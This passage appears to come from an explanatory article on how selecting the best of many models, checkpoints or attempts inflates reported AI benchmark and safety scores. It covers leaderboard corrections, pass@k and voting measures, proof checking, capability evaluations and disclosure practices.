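2. It repeats this many times to see how much the gaps between models vary by luck.
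3. It removes a model from the list only if the model trails another by more than luck could explain, after allowing for the number of comparisons.

On the six tasks that the paper calibrated to real leaderboard data, the sets contained between 8 and 35 models.

Xu and colleagues found similar uncertainty on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In February 2026, two of the leaderboard's 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%. To estimate how inflated the winner's score was, the researchers repeatedly drew about 270 tasks at random, ranked the entries on them, and compared the winner's score on those tasks with its score on all 500. After adjusting for the smaller number of tasks, they found an average excess of 0.9 points.

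The two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of these draws. The researchers put 13 entries in the top tier using 80% intervals for each entry's rank, and 24 using 95% intervals. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

The researchers applied the correction to 14 benchmarks. It lowered the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest reduction on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The average error in the top score was 2.4 points without the correction and 0.7 with it.

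#### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

None of these methods can account for variants that a company tested but never submitted. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a lead is no longer credible.

One model on the Open LLM Leaderboard led a rival by 2.61 standard errors. If the two were equally good, luck would produce a lead that large about 0.45% of the time. If the company had picked the best of k variants, the probability would be at most k times as large. That guarantees a probability below 5% for up to 11 variants, fewer than the 27 that Meta tested on Arena. Chance affects the scores of variants of one model in similar ways, which raises the limit to between 13 and 17 variants under the assumptions that Yang and Chen use as illustrations. They can't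 tell which assumption is right for a particular company, because outsiders never see the hidden variants.

Most leads on that leaderboard are too small for hidden variants to matter. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers. Even before correcting for selection, the higher-ranked model had a statistically significant lead in only three pairs.

#### Watching the scores arrive

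Checking results repeatedly can also cause errors, because each check is another chance to see a misleading gap between models. Khosravi and Huo (*Rank Confidence Sequences*, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and recalculated ordinary 95% rank intervals 200 times as the results came in. In 30% to 51% of runs, at least one interval was wrong at some point.

Their alternative measures evidence with bets, as the PACE rule for accepting changes does, using separate bets for each pair of models. It discards any ranking that the accumulated evidence contradicts and reports only what all the remaining rankings have in common. With 95% probability, everything it reports is correct at every check. The method requires all models to answer the same items, so it doesn't apply to Arena's head-to-head votes.

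Arena's rankings have other weaknesses. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang et al., 2026) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model comes first. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena comparisons in 116 languages and found that nearly two thirds of the decisive votes cancel out. More votes would make the overall ranking more precise, but it could still be wrong for a particular group of users.

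### One attempt or many

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each question and on who picks the final answer. Three measures are common.

- *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k answers is right.
- *Best-of-n accuracy* is the probability that the answer a scorer ranks highest among n is right.
- *Majority-vote accuracy* is the probability that the most common of n answers is right.

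To estimate pass@k for a question, a developer generates n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that are right. The estimate is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no right answer. Each group is a fair sample of k attempts, so the estimate is right on average. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ gives results that are too low on average.

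Suppose a model answers a math question ten times. Three answers are right, four give the same wrong number, and three are wrong in different ways. A scorer ranks the right answers first, fourth and seventh, and ranks two copies of the common wrong answer second and third. The table shows the average result over all possible groups of answers, with ties in the vote broken at random.

| Answers used | Pass@k | Best-of-n | Majority vote |
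|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 92% | 56% | 35% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With five answers, at least one is almost always right, but the scorer picks a right one only about half the time. With all ten, the answer the scorer rates highest happens to be right, while voting selects the common wrong answer.

A high pass@k shows that the model can produce right answers, which is useful if the user can recognise them, for example by running a program against reliable tests. It is not very informative for questions with few possible answers, because someone guessing among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Best-of-n accuracy measures the model and the scorer together, so it describes what a user of both would receive. Majority-vote accuracy describes a system without a scorer, but only for questions where separate answers can match. Pass@1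 is the relevant figure if the user will see a single answer with no selection.

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model solved 88.0% of tasks on SRE-Bench in one attempt and 99.2% within four. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out the logic of a program without its source code. If each attempt had an independent 88% chance of success on every task, four attempts would solve 99.98%. The lower actual figure suggests that a few tasks were much harder for the model than the rest.

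The 99.2% and the 88.0% measure different things, so the first is not an inflated estimate of the second. The 99.2% would be misleading only if a reader took it as the chance that one attempt succeeds, or compared it with another model's single-attempt result.

### Proofs and success rates

Some answers can be checked exactly. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that verifies that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If it accepts a proof, the theorem is true, whether the model succeeded on its first attempt or its thousandth. Selecting the proof from many attempts cannot inflate this result, because the proof will pass again if it is rechecked. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, since the model may have proved something easier.

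A model that proves a theorem in 0.1% of attempts has a 63% chance of finding at least one proof in 1,000 attempts. Making many attempts and checking each with a proof checker can be an excellent way to solve an open problem. But readers can't tell from the published proof whether the model succeeds once in two attempts or once in a million, or how many other problems it failed to solve. If a company tries its model on 200 open problems and publishes five correct proofs, the model solved 2.5% of the problems it tried.

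In its announcement, OpenAI makes both kinds of claim about mathematics. It reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and that Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The 98% is a success rate on a defined set of problems. The solved open problems are results, which remain valid however many attempts they took, but a mathematician can't use them to estimate how likely the model is to solve the next one.

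Ordinary software tests are less reliable than proof checkers because they cover only some inputs. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's programs is right, and another one in 1,000 is wrong but passes all the tests. A developer who generates programs until one passes has a 50% chance of getting a wrong one. Running the same tests again would not reveal the error, but testing the program on new inputs might.

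### Safety claims

During training, developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and may release the one that looks safest. Suppose 20 checkpoints each respond harmfully to 1% of prompts of some type, and the developer tests each one on 500 such prompts. Each checkpoint fails five times on average. If their failures are independent, the one with the fewest failures averages about 1.4, a rate of 0.28%.

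If users later send a million such prompts, the developer would expect about 2,800 harmful responses, but the model would produce about 10,000. A fixed safety limit doesn't solve the problem. If the developer requires no more than two failures in 500, a checkpoint chosen in advance has a 12% chance of passing, but there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 20 passes.

Real checkpoints tend to fail on some of the same prompts, which makes the bias smaller. The developer can measure the chosen checkpoint's true failure rate by testing it on new prompts, but this takes many prompts when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, the developer would need to see no failures on about 600 new prompts.

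#### Looking for the most a model can do

When evaluators test whether a model has a dangerous ability, they deliberately look for its best result. They try different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts, because a determined attacker would do the same. A model that carries out a working attack on its 50th attempt has the ability, despite the 49 failures. When OpenAI tested Astra's ability to exploit software flaws, the model found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which would count even if it had failed at everything else.

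If the search finds nothing, the evidence is weaker. After 50 independent failures, the chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. A better prompt or tool might also succeed where those attempts failed.

The winner's curse also applies when evaluators try many combinations of prompts and tools and report the success rate of the best one. They can search thoroughly without inflating the score by choosing the combination on one set of tasks and measuring its success rate on another.

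Recent tasks can serve as the separate set. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen older software vulnerabilities before the test, so it built a new evaluation from vulnerabilities that had appeared in the previous three months.

### What a report should disclose

A reader can judge a selected result much better with four pieces of information. The table shows how a developer might report the checkpoint example after testing the winner on new prompts.

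| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 20 checkpoints |
| Selection rule | Fewest harmful responses |
| Data used for selection | The same 500 prompts for every checkpoint |
| Held-out result | 19 harmful responses to 2,000 new prompts, or 0.95% (95% interval: 0.6% to 1.5%) |

The reported number of candidates should include those the developer abandoned, as well as any changes to prompts, tools and scoring methods that the developer made after seeing results. When a search uses earlier scores to generate new candidates, the count alone understates the risk of an inflated score, so the report should also describe the feedback the search received. If the system makes several attempts per question, readers also need to know how many it made and how it chose the final answer.

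Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask companies how many variants they tested and request a record showing that they fixed the list of variants before seeing any benchmark results. The reported number is hard to verify, but a leaderboard can avoid relying on it by scoring the submitted model again on new items.

A developer can disclose how it chose a model without the test being published. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, use a game-theory model to argue for keeping tasks private. If a leaderboard always uses the same published tasks, companies have little reason to improve at anything else, whereas drawing tasks at random from a private pool gives them a reason to improve more broadly. Drawing more tasks in each round makes the scores less noisy, but if the leaderboard reveals the tasks afterwards, companies also learn more quickly what it tends to test. Truong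 and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep adding new kinds of tasks to the pool.
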